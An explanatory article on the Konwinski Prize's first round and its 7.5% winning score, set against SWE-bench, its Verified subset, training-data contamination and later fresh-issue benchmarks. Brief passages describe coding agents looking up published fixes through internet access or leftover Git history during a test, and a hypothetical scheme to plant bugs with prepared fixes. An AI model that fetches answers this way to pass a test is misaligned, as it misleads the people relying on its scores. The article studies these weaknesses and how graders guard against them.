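# The Konwinski Prize's first round and its 7.5% winning score

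## SWE-bench and the problem of published answers, 2023 to 2024

The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, is a contest for AI systems that fix software bugs. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024. He promised $1 million to the first entrant whose open model reached 90% on a new coding test, as Albergotti reported in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (2024). The winner of the first round, announced in July 2025, solved 9 of 120 problems, a score of 7.5%. The best systems that summer scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a similar public test. Arguments about the prize mostly concern that gap, and they start from the fact that anyone could read the older test's answers.

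### From a fixed bug to a test problem

Open-source programmers mostly work in public, on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault in a project or wants a new feature posts a report, called an issue, on the project's page. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that often includes new automated tests. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the project. The issue, the changes and the tests all stay on the site.

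Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this public record to build *SWE-bench*, a test for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and discarded it if the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

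For each problem, the AI system receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix. It must return a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The median human fix changes only about 15 lines, usually inside one function, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

SWE-bench grades each patch with two sets of tests that the system does not see. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both sets, and a patch that does not apply cleanly to the code scores zero. The headline figure, the resolve rate, is the share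 of issues that a system resolves.

One of the paper's worked examples comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read QDP files, a plain-text format for tables of data. A user complained that it recognized the commands in these files only in capital letters. A file with the line `read serr 1 2` crashed it, although the QDP program itself accepts either case. The human fix changed two lines. One made the pattern that recognizes each line ignore case, and the other did the same for "NO", the format's marker for a missing value. The researchers gave the right file to Claude 2, a model that Anthropic released in 2023. Claude 2 made its edit close to the right place, but it only changed the pattern `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`, so lower-case commands now matched and upper-case ones no longer did. The problem has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and eight PASS_TO_PASS tests. Claude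 2's patch failed the FAIL_TO_PASS test and broke existing tests, so the result was "not resolved".

In 2023, models failed to resolve most SWE-bench issues. Claude 2 had the best result in the original paper, resolving 1.96% of the issues when an ordinary text search chose which files to show it. Scores then rose quickly, partly because of better scaffolds, the programs that let a model search files, run code and revise its patch. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

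### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge how far its models could work on their own, and its staff noticed that some problems were close to impossible. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request, so a system working from the issue alone could not have guessed it.

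OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 problems. Three people rated each problem, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. In total, the screening removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers used 500 of the remaining problems to create SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024. It soon became the version on which most developers reported scores.

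Scores on Verified and on the full benchmark are not directly comparable. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the best open scaffold that OpenAI tried. Some of the increase came from Verified having a larger share of easy problems. Fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But resolve rates also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had mainly removed broken problems. Any comparison between Verified and a newly collected test has to account for this screening before a difference in scores is attributed to contamination.

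### Three ways a public test can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without improving its ability. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text and code, and GitHub is an obvious source. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares the effect to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not remember every answer, but they will do better than those who never saw them.

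Tuning to the leaderboard can inflate a score even if the model has never seen any of the answers. A team that runs the same 500 problems every week, and keeps whichever prompt or tool scores higher, will gradually fit its system to the particular features of the 12 projects the problems come from. Jimenez and colleagues had supplied a separate set of 225 problems from six other projects for tuning, but teams were not required to limit their tuning to that set. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, found that submitters did not have to disclose how they got their results, and that some teams had designed their systems specifically for the benchmark. These findings show that teams had the opportunity to overfit, but nobody could tell from the leaderboard how many points overfitting added.

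An agent can also look up the fix during the run. With an internet connection, it could open the original pull request. Even offline, it might find the fix in its own copy of the project. The version-control program Git stores a project's whole history, so a carelessly made copy includes changes from after the issue. To guard against both, the research group Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all history later than the issue when it runs the benchmark, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

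A fresh-issue test uses issues that appeared after the developers had finished or submitted the model. This prevents contamination, since nobody can train on a fix that does not exist yet. It also prevents a team from tuning its system to the particular problems, although the team can still tune it to the general format. Using fresh issues does not by itself stop an agent from looking up the fix. Graders need the human fix and its tests to score anything, so the answer is usually on GitHub by the time they run the systems. Only isolating the run, as Epoch AI does, prevents the agent from finding it there. The model may also have been trained on years of older code from the same repository, which a human maintainer would have read too.

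Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in the original SWE-bench paper that their collection method could keep supplying issues newer than any model's training data, but the widely quoted benchmark stayed fixed.

### What people knew in December 2024

The top score on the SWE-bench website was 55% when Konwinski announced his prize, according to Albergotti. The figure almost certainly refers to SWE-bench Verified, because Martinez and Franch date the first 55% on the Lite leaderboard to January 2025, and scores on the full set were much lower. The record on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, but in 2024 a top score of 55% seemed to show that the problems were hard. Albergotti wrote that contaminated training data often inflated benchmark scores, but that SWE-bench had still proved challenging. Konwinski worried that anyone could download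 the problems.

OpenAI shared the suspicion. Its announcement of Verified warned that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks". The evidence for such statements was weaker than their wording suggests, and most of it showed only that models could have seen the answers in training. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-Bench+* that over 94% of the issues were older than the training cutoffs of the models they studied. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) searched The Stack, a public collection of code that several developers have used for training. They found between 83% and 92% of the projects in SWE-bench Lite there, depending on the version of The Stack.

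A model may not remember text it has seen, so Ramos and colleagues also tested for memorization. They gave models the files that contained the human fixes and measured how well each model predicted them. Their main measure, negative log-likelihood, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each successive word fragment. A value near zero means the model could almost reproduce the file from memory. Codegen-multi, an open model with training data up to 2022, scored 0.38 on the Lite files, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 68% for each correct fragment. It predicted new code much less well. Llama 3.1, a newer and far more heavily trained model from Meta, showed only limited signs of memorization.

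Two things weaken this evidence in either direction. Most of a fixed file is code that existed before the fix, so a low value may reflect familiarity with the project rather than with the answer. The method also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it covered only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while the leading entries on the leaderboard mostly ran on closed models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

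The dates of the issues offered another check, since models that were reciting answers should do better on old issues than on recent ones. When given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. Jimenez and colleagues took the small difference as a promising sign. But the later figure rests on roughly eleven successes among 244 issues, too few to reveal anything short of a large effect. The result also doesn't show whether the much stronger systems of late 2024 were reciting answers.

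Aleithan and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They collected 548 issues from November 2023 to August 2024, later than the training data of every model they ran, and reported that resolve rates fell sharply. AutoCodeRover, a scaffold running GPT-4o, went from 18.83% on the leaderboard to 3.83%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the leaderboard counts every patch that passes the tests, while the 3.83% counts only patches that the researchers judged correct by hand. Their paper also lists how many patches passed the tests, which allows a fairer comparison.

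| System | Leaderboard score | New issues, tests passed | New issues, judged correct by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RAG + GPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 3.6% | 0.55% |
| SWE-RAG + GPT-4 | 1.31% | 4.2% | 0.73% |
| SWE-agent + GPT-4 | 12.47% | 3.6% to 5.8% | 0.55% |
| AutoCodeRover + GPT-4o | 18.83% | 7.7% to 8.4% | 3.83% |

(The ranges are there because the paper's subtotals and totals disagree for two of the systems.)

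Counted this way, the two stronger systems still lost more than half of their scores, which is equally consistent with contamination and tuning. The two weakest systems scored higher on the new issues than on the old ones, with GPT-3.5 scoring about twenty times as high, which suggests that the new problems had looser tests. The mix of projects had also changed. Django, which made up more than a third of the original benchmark, dropped out because it does not track its issues on GitHub. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the leaderboard, but it does not show how much of the fall was due to training data.

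The same researchers also documented a different kind of leak, in which the solution appeared in the issue report or the comments below it. Of 251 SWE-agent patches that passed the tests on the full benchmark, 82 were for such issues. On Verified, the count was 37 out of 112, even though that set had been screened. These issues are too easy for any system that reads carefully, whatever its training data, and a new issue can have the same defect unless someone checks for it.

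Another check is whether a system's patch matches the human one word for word. SWE-bench (2025), a post on the benchmark's own site, later described a script for this. An exact match may not mean that the system had seen the published fix. In the original paper, a small model exactly reproduced the human fix for one issue, but that fix only deleted a space.

In December 2024, there was strong evidence that models had been able to see the answers and some evidence that an older model remembered the code, but no one had measured how much this affected the scores of the systems at the top of the leaderboard. Direct evidence about leading closed models came in February 2026, when OpenAI reported that every one it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

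## The rules of the first round, December 2024 to March 2025

Konwinski announced the K Prize on 11 December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. He posted the offer on Twitter from the stage, standing with D. Sculley, head of the contest website Kaggle, and Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, two of the creators of SWE-bench. The test would be a new version of SWE-bench. In a post the next day, Konwinski listed three aims: to measure how AI coders perform "when they can't cheat", to demonstrate a better way to benchmark, and to advance AI in the open.

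Konwinski had admired SWE-bench from the start because it was hard and used real bugs, but he wondered how its leaderboard would change if nobody could see the test. The idea of a contest came partly from the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for better predictions of how customers would rate films. When Konwinski was a graduate student at Berkeley, that contest inspired his friend Matei Zaharia to create Apache Spark, the data-processing software that later grew into Databricks.

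### Who could enter

Every entry had to use open-source code and an open-weight model, which excluded the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Konwinski's stated reason was mostly personal. He had worked on Spark as an open project and wanted entrants to have the same experience of building on each other's work. He also told Albergotti that the prize would encourage "small AI", meaning progress from better ideas rather than ever more data and computing power. Instead of training their own model, entrants could download an existing one, such as a version of Meta's Llama, and put their effort into the scaffold.

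Requiring open-weight models also made the contest easier to police, although Konwinski did not give this as a reason. A system built on a closed model sends each issue over the internet to the model developer's servers, and the developer can update the model at any time. With an open-weight model, the organizers could keep a complete copy of the entry and run it on a machine without internet access.

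The contest could not settle Konwinski's question about the leaderboard, because most of the systems whose scores he doubted ran on closed models and could not enter.

### Who ran the contest

Konwinski had the idea in early 2024 and assembled a small team: Chris Rytting, Justin Fiedler, Alex Shaw, K. Tighe and Lindsey Gregory. They adapted Jimenez and Yang's software for turning merged pull requests into test problems, and the two researchers advised them. Kaggle, which belongs to Google and has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, provided the website and the machines that ran the entries. According to Albergotti, Kaggle also offered computing power to small developers who could not afford their own.

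In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, Konwinski (2025) announced the launch of the Laude Institute, a nonprofit for computer science researchers, on 23 June 2025, three months after entries had closed. He committed $100 million to it. The people were largely the same, with Rytting, Fiedler, Tighe and Gregory as co-founders and Shaw on the founding staff. Laude's terms of use refer to "K-Prize Competition Rules", which suggests that the institute took over at least some of the contest's administration.

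### From entry to score

Teams had three months to build a system and submit it to Kaggle, which kept a running leaderboard. Entries closed on 12 March 2025, after 616 teams had taken part. The organizers began to collect the real test only after that, as Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. They planned to name the winners on 11 June and accepted no submissions in the meantime.

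Kaggle kept the entries unchanged for three months, then ran them without network access on the issues collected during that time. Kaggle staff describe this procedure in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). The grading worked as in SWE-bench.

The winter leaderboard was provisional because it could only use issues that already existed. A team could tune its system to those issues, as teams did with SWE-bench, but the tuning would help in the final ranking only if it also worked on new issues.

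Entries also had to run on modest hardware. A commenter in an online discussion of the launch gave the limits as four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and about four to six minutes per issue. These secondhand figures give only a rough idea of what an entry could do. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four have 96 gigabytes. Developers commonly store a model at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes and fits, while one with 70 billion takes 140 gigabytes and does not. Compressing the larger model to half a byte per parameter would reduce it to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model released that December, has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 gigabytes even with that compression.

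The time limit was just as tight. At four to six minutes each, 120 issues take between eight and twelve hours. In that time, a system had to find the relevant lines in a large codebase, write a patch and do whatever checking it could for each issue. A scaffold that writes many candidate patches and tests each one would have had time for only a few per issue. The same commenter thought that a 90% score was practically impossible under these limits.

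Kaggle did not rank the teams by resolve rate alone. CLIST, a site that tracks programming contests, lists the K Prize under "custom metric" and shows one competitor in 189th place with a score of −0.03 from before the final test. A share of issues can't be negative, so the metric must have included a penalty, most likely for wrong patches. If wrong patches were penalized, a system could score higher by skipping an issue than by submitting a doubtful patch, and an entry that skipped more issues could outrank one that resolved more. The 7.5% reported in July is a plain resolve rate and may not be the number that decided the ranking.

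### The prize money

Konwinski paid for the prizes himself. Albergotti reported that the best entry would receive at least $50,000 whatever its score. The prizes rose with the scores, and the total pool reportedly ranged from $100,000 to $1,225,000. The winner of the first round received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. When entries closed in March, Konwinski repeated his offer, which was not tied to that round, of $1 million for the first open-source AI to pass 90%.

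Several people pointed out that an AI able to fix 90% of new bugs would be worth far more than the $1 million prize. Konwinski did not dispute this. He described the money as a kind of thank-you to people who publish their work anyway, and he claimed no rights to the winning systems. He told Albergotti that the point was "to get people to stay up late and try to make progress".

The 90% threshold was also reachable only if nearly all the tests were fair. In 2026, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct patches, despite the earlier screening. If the K Prize's new issues had faulty tests at the same rate, a system could have scored only about 84% through good programming alone. To pass 90%, it would also have had to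 guess what some of the faulty tests required.

### Why the answers could not be in the training data

Konwinski's argument for the design begins with contamination. He thought it likely even if SWE-bench's creators had kept the test set private, because most models train on the public projects it comes from. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks written by experts, cites later evidence that supports his suspicion. Liang and colleagues found that leading models reproduced SWE-bench's human fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

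The K Prize dealt with this by locking the entries before the test existed. Once a team had submitted its code and model to Kaggle, it could not retrain the model or adjust the scaffold. This part of the argument is solid, and the open-weight rule helped most here.

The answers also had to be newer than the entries. Konwinski promised to collect the test set after the deadline, but an issue collected in April may have been on GitHub since January. Digital Watch describes the contest as using only issues that users submitted after the deadline, which would exclude such cases. If the organizers had gone by the date of the fix instead, a team could have trained its model on the early discussion of an issue, or even on a proposed fix that was still waiting for approval. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, recommends this looser rule, under which a change only has to be merged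 after the model's training cutoff. The difference was probably small in practice. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so only a team that did its own training shortly before the deadline could have picked up such material.

Finally, an entry must not be able to look up the answer while it runs. Running the entries offline blocked their access to GitHub, but the organizers also had to remove all later history from the project copies, as Epoch AI does.

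If the organizers met all these conditions, no entry could have memorized or looked up the published fix for a test issue. This is better protection than a secret test, which can leak through a careless upload or a dishonest insider, and which entrants can gradually learn about by submitting repeatedly. The K Prize had no test to steal before the deadline, and a copy stolen afterward would have been useless because nobody could change an entry.

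The protection lasts for only one use. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* argues for treating test data as leaked once anyone has shared it online. Its authors work for a company that hosts contests, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the rule is sensible for any test built from public code. Under this rule, each round of the K Prize needs new issues and another wait of several months. A higher score in a later round could therefore mean better systems or easier issues.

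### Familiar code and planted bugs

New issues still come from old projects, so a model may already know how the maintainers organize their code, which functions tend to break and how they usually write a fix. Some new problems may also closely resemble old ones. In the Astropy example from SWE-bench, the software recognized commands in QDP files only when they were in capital letters. If a user reported the same fault in Astropy's reader for another file format after the deadline, a model that had seen the QDP fix would already know most of the answer. Someone would have to compare the new problem with older code to find this overlap, because the issue's date wouldn't reveal it.

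Other benchmarks have tried to reduce the overlap. *SWE-PRBench* used only pull requests from a six-month window. It also marked down popular projects, which are more likely to be in training data, and removed any pull request whose text was too similar to material from known benchmark projects. *SWE-PRBench* still concludes that these steps could not fully eliminate the risk. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* went further and gave systems newly written tasks in codebases they were unlikely to know.

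Whether an AI's familiarity with the test's projects is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to show how well the AI can maintain popular open-source software, there is no reason to remove that familiarity, since the AI will have the same advantage in real use. For a company with private code, a test on well-known projects is likely to be too optimistic. In either case, familiarity makes the test easier, so it can't explain a low score.

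The commenter who described the hardware limits also explained how a dishonest entrant could get around the deadline. The entrant would secretly find undiscovered bugs in many projects, write fixes and train a model on them. After the deadline, the entrant would report the bugs and propose the prepared fixes. The reports would look to the organizers like any other new issues.

The commenter thought the scheme was unlikely to work and not worth the trouble. The maintainers of each project would have to accept the fix, the change would need suitable tests, and the organizers would then have to select that issue for the contest. The scheme would also be traceable, since GitHub shows who reported a bug and who proposed the fix.

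Planting issues could never have won the $1 million prize. Scoring above 90% on 120 issues takes at least 109 correct patches, so a system that could resolve nine by itself would have needed another 100 planted issues. But nine correct patches were enough to win the $50,000 first prize, so two or three planted issues might have changed the winner.

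## Nine of 120 issues: the result of July 2025

Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, an engineer from Brazil who worked alone, won the first round of the K Prize. His system resolved 9 of the 120 issues, the best result among the 616 teams that entered. Konwinski announced the result on Twitter in a post dated 24 July 2025, which the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2025) reproduced.

Konwinski had planned to name the winners on 11 June, so the result came about six weeks late. The delay gave no entrant an advantage, because Kaggle had kept the entries unchanged since March. But it meant the winning system was at least four months old when the public learned its score.

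Rocha de Andrade received $50,000, the guaranteed minimum for first place, with nothing extra for his score. The prize pool reportedly started at $100,000, so the $50,000 that ITC.ua gives as the whole fund for the round is probably the first prize alone. Albergotti had written that Konwinski wanted to attract smaller, independent researchers, and in that respect the contest worked as intended, since one of them won.

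### The winning system and the other scores

Konwinski did not name the model behind the winning system in his post. One that would have fitted the reported hardware is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model that Alibaba released in November 2024. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so an entrant could have put a copy on each of the four processors and worked on several patches at once.

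Whatever the model, the scaffold also had to check whether each patch was good enough to submit. This check was especially important in the K Prize because of how Kaggle ranked teams.

CLIST shows a competitor in 13th place with a final score of 0.00, but that system may still have resolved some issues. On the provisional leaderboard that spring, 189th place had a score of −0.03, and CLIST recorded −1 for 526th place. The simplest rule that fits these numbers adds a point for each correct patch, subtracts a point for each wrong one, ignores skipped issues and divides the total by the number of issues. Under that rule, a system that submitted a wrong patch for every issue would score −1.

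If the final ranking used this rule, a system with 9 correct patches and 2 wrong ones would score 7/120, or about 0.06, while a system with 15 correct and 20 wrong would score −5/120, or about −0.04, and rank lower despite resolving more issues. Submitting a patch would raise a team's expected score only if the patch was more likely to be right than wrong. A system that could fix perhaps one issue in ten would therefore do best to skip most of them, if it could distinguish its good patches from its bad ones.

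A single net point would be worth 1/120, or 0.008, which rounds to 0.01, so the 13th-place score of 0.00 would mean exactly as many correct patches as wrong ones, possibly none of either. A system that skipped all 120 issues would also have scored zero, so at most 12 of the 616 teams could have beaten it.

The winner had nine correct patches and scored at least as high as 13th place, so it could have submitted at most nine wrong ones. It would then have skipped at least 102 issues, and the 7.5% would describe a cautious system that was right at least half the time when it submitted a patch. If it had tried every issue, it might have resolved a few more but also submitted many wrong patches. SWE-bench has no penalty for wrong patches, so skipping an issue can't improve a system's score there.

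These conclusions depend on the assumed rule. The −1 could instead be a code for an entry that crashed, and a smaller penalty would allow for more wrong patches.

### How much nine successes can show

A score on 120 issues is an estimate of a system's true resolve rate, meaning the share it would resolve given an unlimited supply of similar issues. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty when successes are few. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed 7.5% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

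|0.075 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/120)

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 4.0% to 13.6%. Bad luck therefore cannot explain the gap between 7.5% and 75%, which would mean resolving about 90 of the 120 issues. Smaller differences are much less certain. A system with a true rate of 10% would resolve nine issues or fewer about 23% of the time. Narrowing the uncertainty to two percentage points either way would take roughly 670 issues.

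The calculation also assumes that the issues are independent. If many of them came from the same few projects, a system that handled one project badly could fail several issues for the same reason. The true uncertainty would then be greater than the formula gives.

Choosing the best of many entries adds a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. If 20 equally good systems each had a true rate of 4%, any one of them would have only about a 5% chance of resolving nine or more issues. But if their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 66%, and that system would appear nearly twice as good as it is.

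The real bias was probably smaller than in this example. Only a few strong open-weight models fitted on the hardware, so the teams' systems probably tended to succeed and fail on the same issues. Many of the 616 entries were also too weak to have a realistic chance of winning. Even so, the true rate of Rocha de Andrade's system is more likely to be somewhat below 7.5% than above it.

Chance would also affect the $1 million prize if a later round used 120 issues. A system with a true rate of 85% would have about a 4% chance of passing the 90% threshold, while one with a true rate of exactly 90% would miss it more than half the time. With several strong entrants, the organizers could easily award the prize to a system that passed by luck.

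### How people read the result

Konwinski interpreted the result in two rather different ways in remarks to the news site TechCrunch, which ITC.ua relayed. He was pleased that the benchmark was hard, and said the scores would have been different if the big labs had entered their largest models. He saw their absence as part of the design, because an offline contest with limited computing power favors smaller, open models. But he also called the result a reality check. He said that people who believed the hype would expect AI doctors and lawyers, yet the contestants could not even get above 10%.

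The first interpretation is much better supported. The contest did not test medicine or law, and it tested coding only with small open-weight models that had a few minutes per issue. If the largest models would have scored differently, as Konwinski said, then the 7.5% score is weak evidence about whether the hype around them was justified. The 10% mark is not special either, and luck could easily have produced the three more correct patches needed to reach it.

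Some of the coverage dropped the qualification. Digital Watch wrote that "top AI models solved just 7.5% of coding tasks" and described the low results as a wake-up call for companies building AI software engineers, though it reported in the same article that the prize was aimed at smaller models. The rules excluded the leading closed models, and the largest open-weight models would not fit on the hardware. The 7.5% was also the best entry's score, so the typical entry did worse.

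ITC.ua made a different mistake by calling the K Prize the first tournament in "vibe coding". In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an AI and lets it write the code, usually over many exchanges. In the K Prize, the systems worked alone. Rocha de Andrade had submitted his system months earlier and could not give it hints or correct its patches, so the score does not measure what a programmer can achieve with an AI assistant.

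The same article compared the 7.5% with the best SWE-bench scores, which were 75% on Verified and 34% on the full benchmark. The Verified score was ten times the K Prize result, and the full-benchmark score was about four and a half times as high.

### Later rounds and the $1 million

When entries closed in March 2025, Konwinski said the team was already working on the next phase and would use what it had learned from the first. In July, Digital Watch reported that the $1 million was still on offer.

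Web and news searches found no second round as of December 2026. In April 2026, the home page of Laude, the institute behind the contest, featured a benchmark of AI's command-line skills, the first recipients of its Slingshots program and Konwinski's message about the institute's launch, but no new K Prize round. A home page shows only some of an organization's work, but a contest has to advertise for entrants, so a second round would have been hard to miss. Without one, nobody could have won the $1 million.

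## What later tests say about the gap, 2025 to 2026

ITC.ua compared the K Prize result with two SWE-bench scores, 75% on Verified and 34% on the full benchmark. Both sets of issues come from the same 12 projects and the same years, so models had about the same opportunity to train on the answers, and contamination can't explain much of the difference between the two scores. It is more likely that Verified scores are higher because people screened its issues and because developers tend to report scores on Verified, so the systems tested on the full benchmark were probably weaker.

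If the K Prize issues were not screened similarly, 34% is the fairer figure to compare with 7.5%, though the systems behind the two scores worked under very different conditions.

| | Top systems on Verified, July 2025 | K Prize winner |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any, including the largest closed models | Open-weight, small enough for four L4 processors |
| Time per issue | No limit | Reportedly four to six minutes |
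| Scaffold | Teams could tune it on the test problems | Locked in March 2025, before the test existed |
| Issues | 500 that people had screened, from 12 projects | 120 new ones |
| Wrong patches | No penalty | Probably a penalty |
| Published fixes | Often on GitHub before training | Not on GitHub until after the deadline |

The K Prize removed contamination but also changed everything else in the table, so its result alone can't show which change mattered. The developers of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues, similarly complain that SWE-bench scores mix a model's skill with contamination and differences between scaffolds. A better experiment is to run the same model in the same scaffold on old and new issues.

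### The same systems on old and new issues

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on open-weight models. They automated the whole collection process, using a language model for the slow job of working out how to install each project. They then tested each model five times, with the same simple scaffold, on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025.

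| Model | Verified | New issues | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Every model scored lower on the new issues, but each lost less than half of its score. A fall from 75% to 7.5% would be a 90% loss.

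Contamination probably did not cause some of these losses. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their automated process lets through some issues that nobody could solve from the description, whereas human screeners had removed most such issues from Verified. They trained a model to imitate those screeners, but its judgments matched theirs in only 79% of cases on whether an issue was clear and 67% on whether its tests were fair.

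Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, found a larger drop with a stronger model. Their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, had 1,319 issues from 93 projects, dating from January 2024 to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the open-source scaffold OpenHands, resolved 19.25% of them. It resolved 43.2% of the issues in Verified with the same settings, so the relative drop was 55%.

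They suspected overfitting to SWE-bench, so they compared results by project. The system resolved 22.96% of the 216 issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the issues from other projects. The difference is consistent with overfitting, especially since the other projects were smaller and should have been easier, but it could be due to chance. Even on the projects SWE-bench uses, the system's success rate was only about half its rate on Verified.

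The dates of the issues are more informative. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from 2025. If training on published fixes made a large difference, the system should have done better on the older issues, but its resolve rate was roughly level across issues from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The effect could still be larger on Verified, because people have copied and discussed the SWE-bench problems online since 2023, and a model is more likely to memorize text it has seen many times.

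The new issues also needed bigger fixes. The median human fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines in two files, compared with about 15 lines, usually in one function, in the original SWE-bench. The system resolved 48% of issues whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files, and none whose fix touched seven or more. So part of the 55% drop must come from harder issues, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much.

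In the two studies, systems lost between 18% and 55% of their Verified score on newly collected issues, for all reasons combined. A system that scored 75% on Verified would therefore score between 33% and 62% on the new issues. The factors in the other rows of the table must account for most of the remaining drop to 7.5%.

### Looking for remembered fixes

Another way to measure contamination is to remove from Verified the issues a model has probably seen. Developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two steps to infer what the data contains.

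They first test whether the model has trained on the project. They choose snippets that recur in the project's code and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. They show the model the text before that word and count how often it produces the right one. Suppose a model that has never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀. The chance of getting at least *k* of *n* snippets right is then

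*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* snippets out of *n*. If *P*₀ is 10%, a model that completes six of 20 snippets has a *p* of about 0.01, which is good evidence that it has seen the project. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

In the second step, the researchers check, without using the model, whether the human fix was still in the project on the model's training cutoff date. They use that date because developers usually train on recent copies of projects. If similarity alone doesn't settle the question, they put the later code into the old version and run the tests. They count an issue as contaminated if the model has learned about the project and the fix was still in place.

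The researchers checked the method on three open models with known training data. On Verified, it caught about 98% of the contaminated issues and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of the clean ones.

They then recalculated the scores of the ten best Verified submissions as of October 2025, counting only clean issues. The scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet fell the most, from 70.4% (352 of all 500 issues) to 62.1% (108 of the 174 clean ones).

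These results are hard to reconcile with contamination as the main cause of the K Prize gap. A score of 75% on Verified means 375 resolved issues. If contamination alone explained the drop to 7.5%, about 338 of those successes, or nine in ten, would have to depend on the system having seen the answer. But the ten leading systems resolved 62% to 75% of the issues that Wu and colleagues considered clean.

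The effect was larger on problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, where scores fell by 20% to 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when a bug is difficult. That is plausible, but only 21 to 25 of the clean problems were in this group. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet went from solving 14 of 42 problems to 6 of 25, and two more successes would have almost erased the difference. The ten submissions' results are also not independent, because all ten faced the same problems and seven used Claude 4 models.

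The clean issues were also harder as a group. For the Claude 4 systems, 25 of the 174 clean issues were one-to-four-hour problems, compared with 17 of the 326 flagged ones. If the clean issues had the same mix of difficulty as all of Verified, the 11.8% fall would shrink to about 7%.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The method misses fixes that were in an earlier copy of the project but had disappeared by the cutoff date, which Wu and colleagues estimate affect about 3% of Verified issues. It also misses answers that a model learned from issue discussions or other text about the code. And it can't detect tuning to the leaderboard, which may raise scores on both clean and contaminated issues. The true effect of all this exposure could be well above 12%, but it would have to be several times that to explain the gap.

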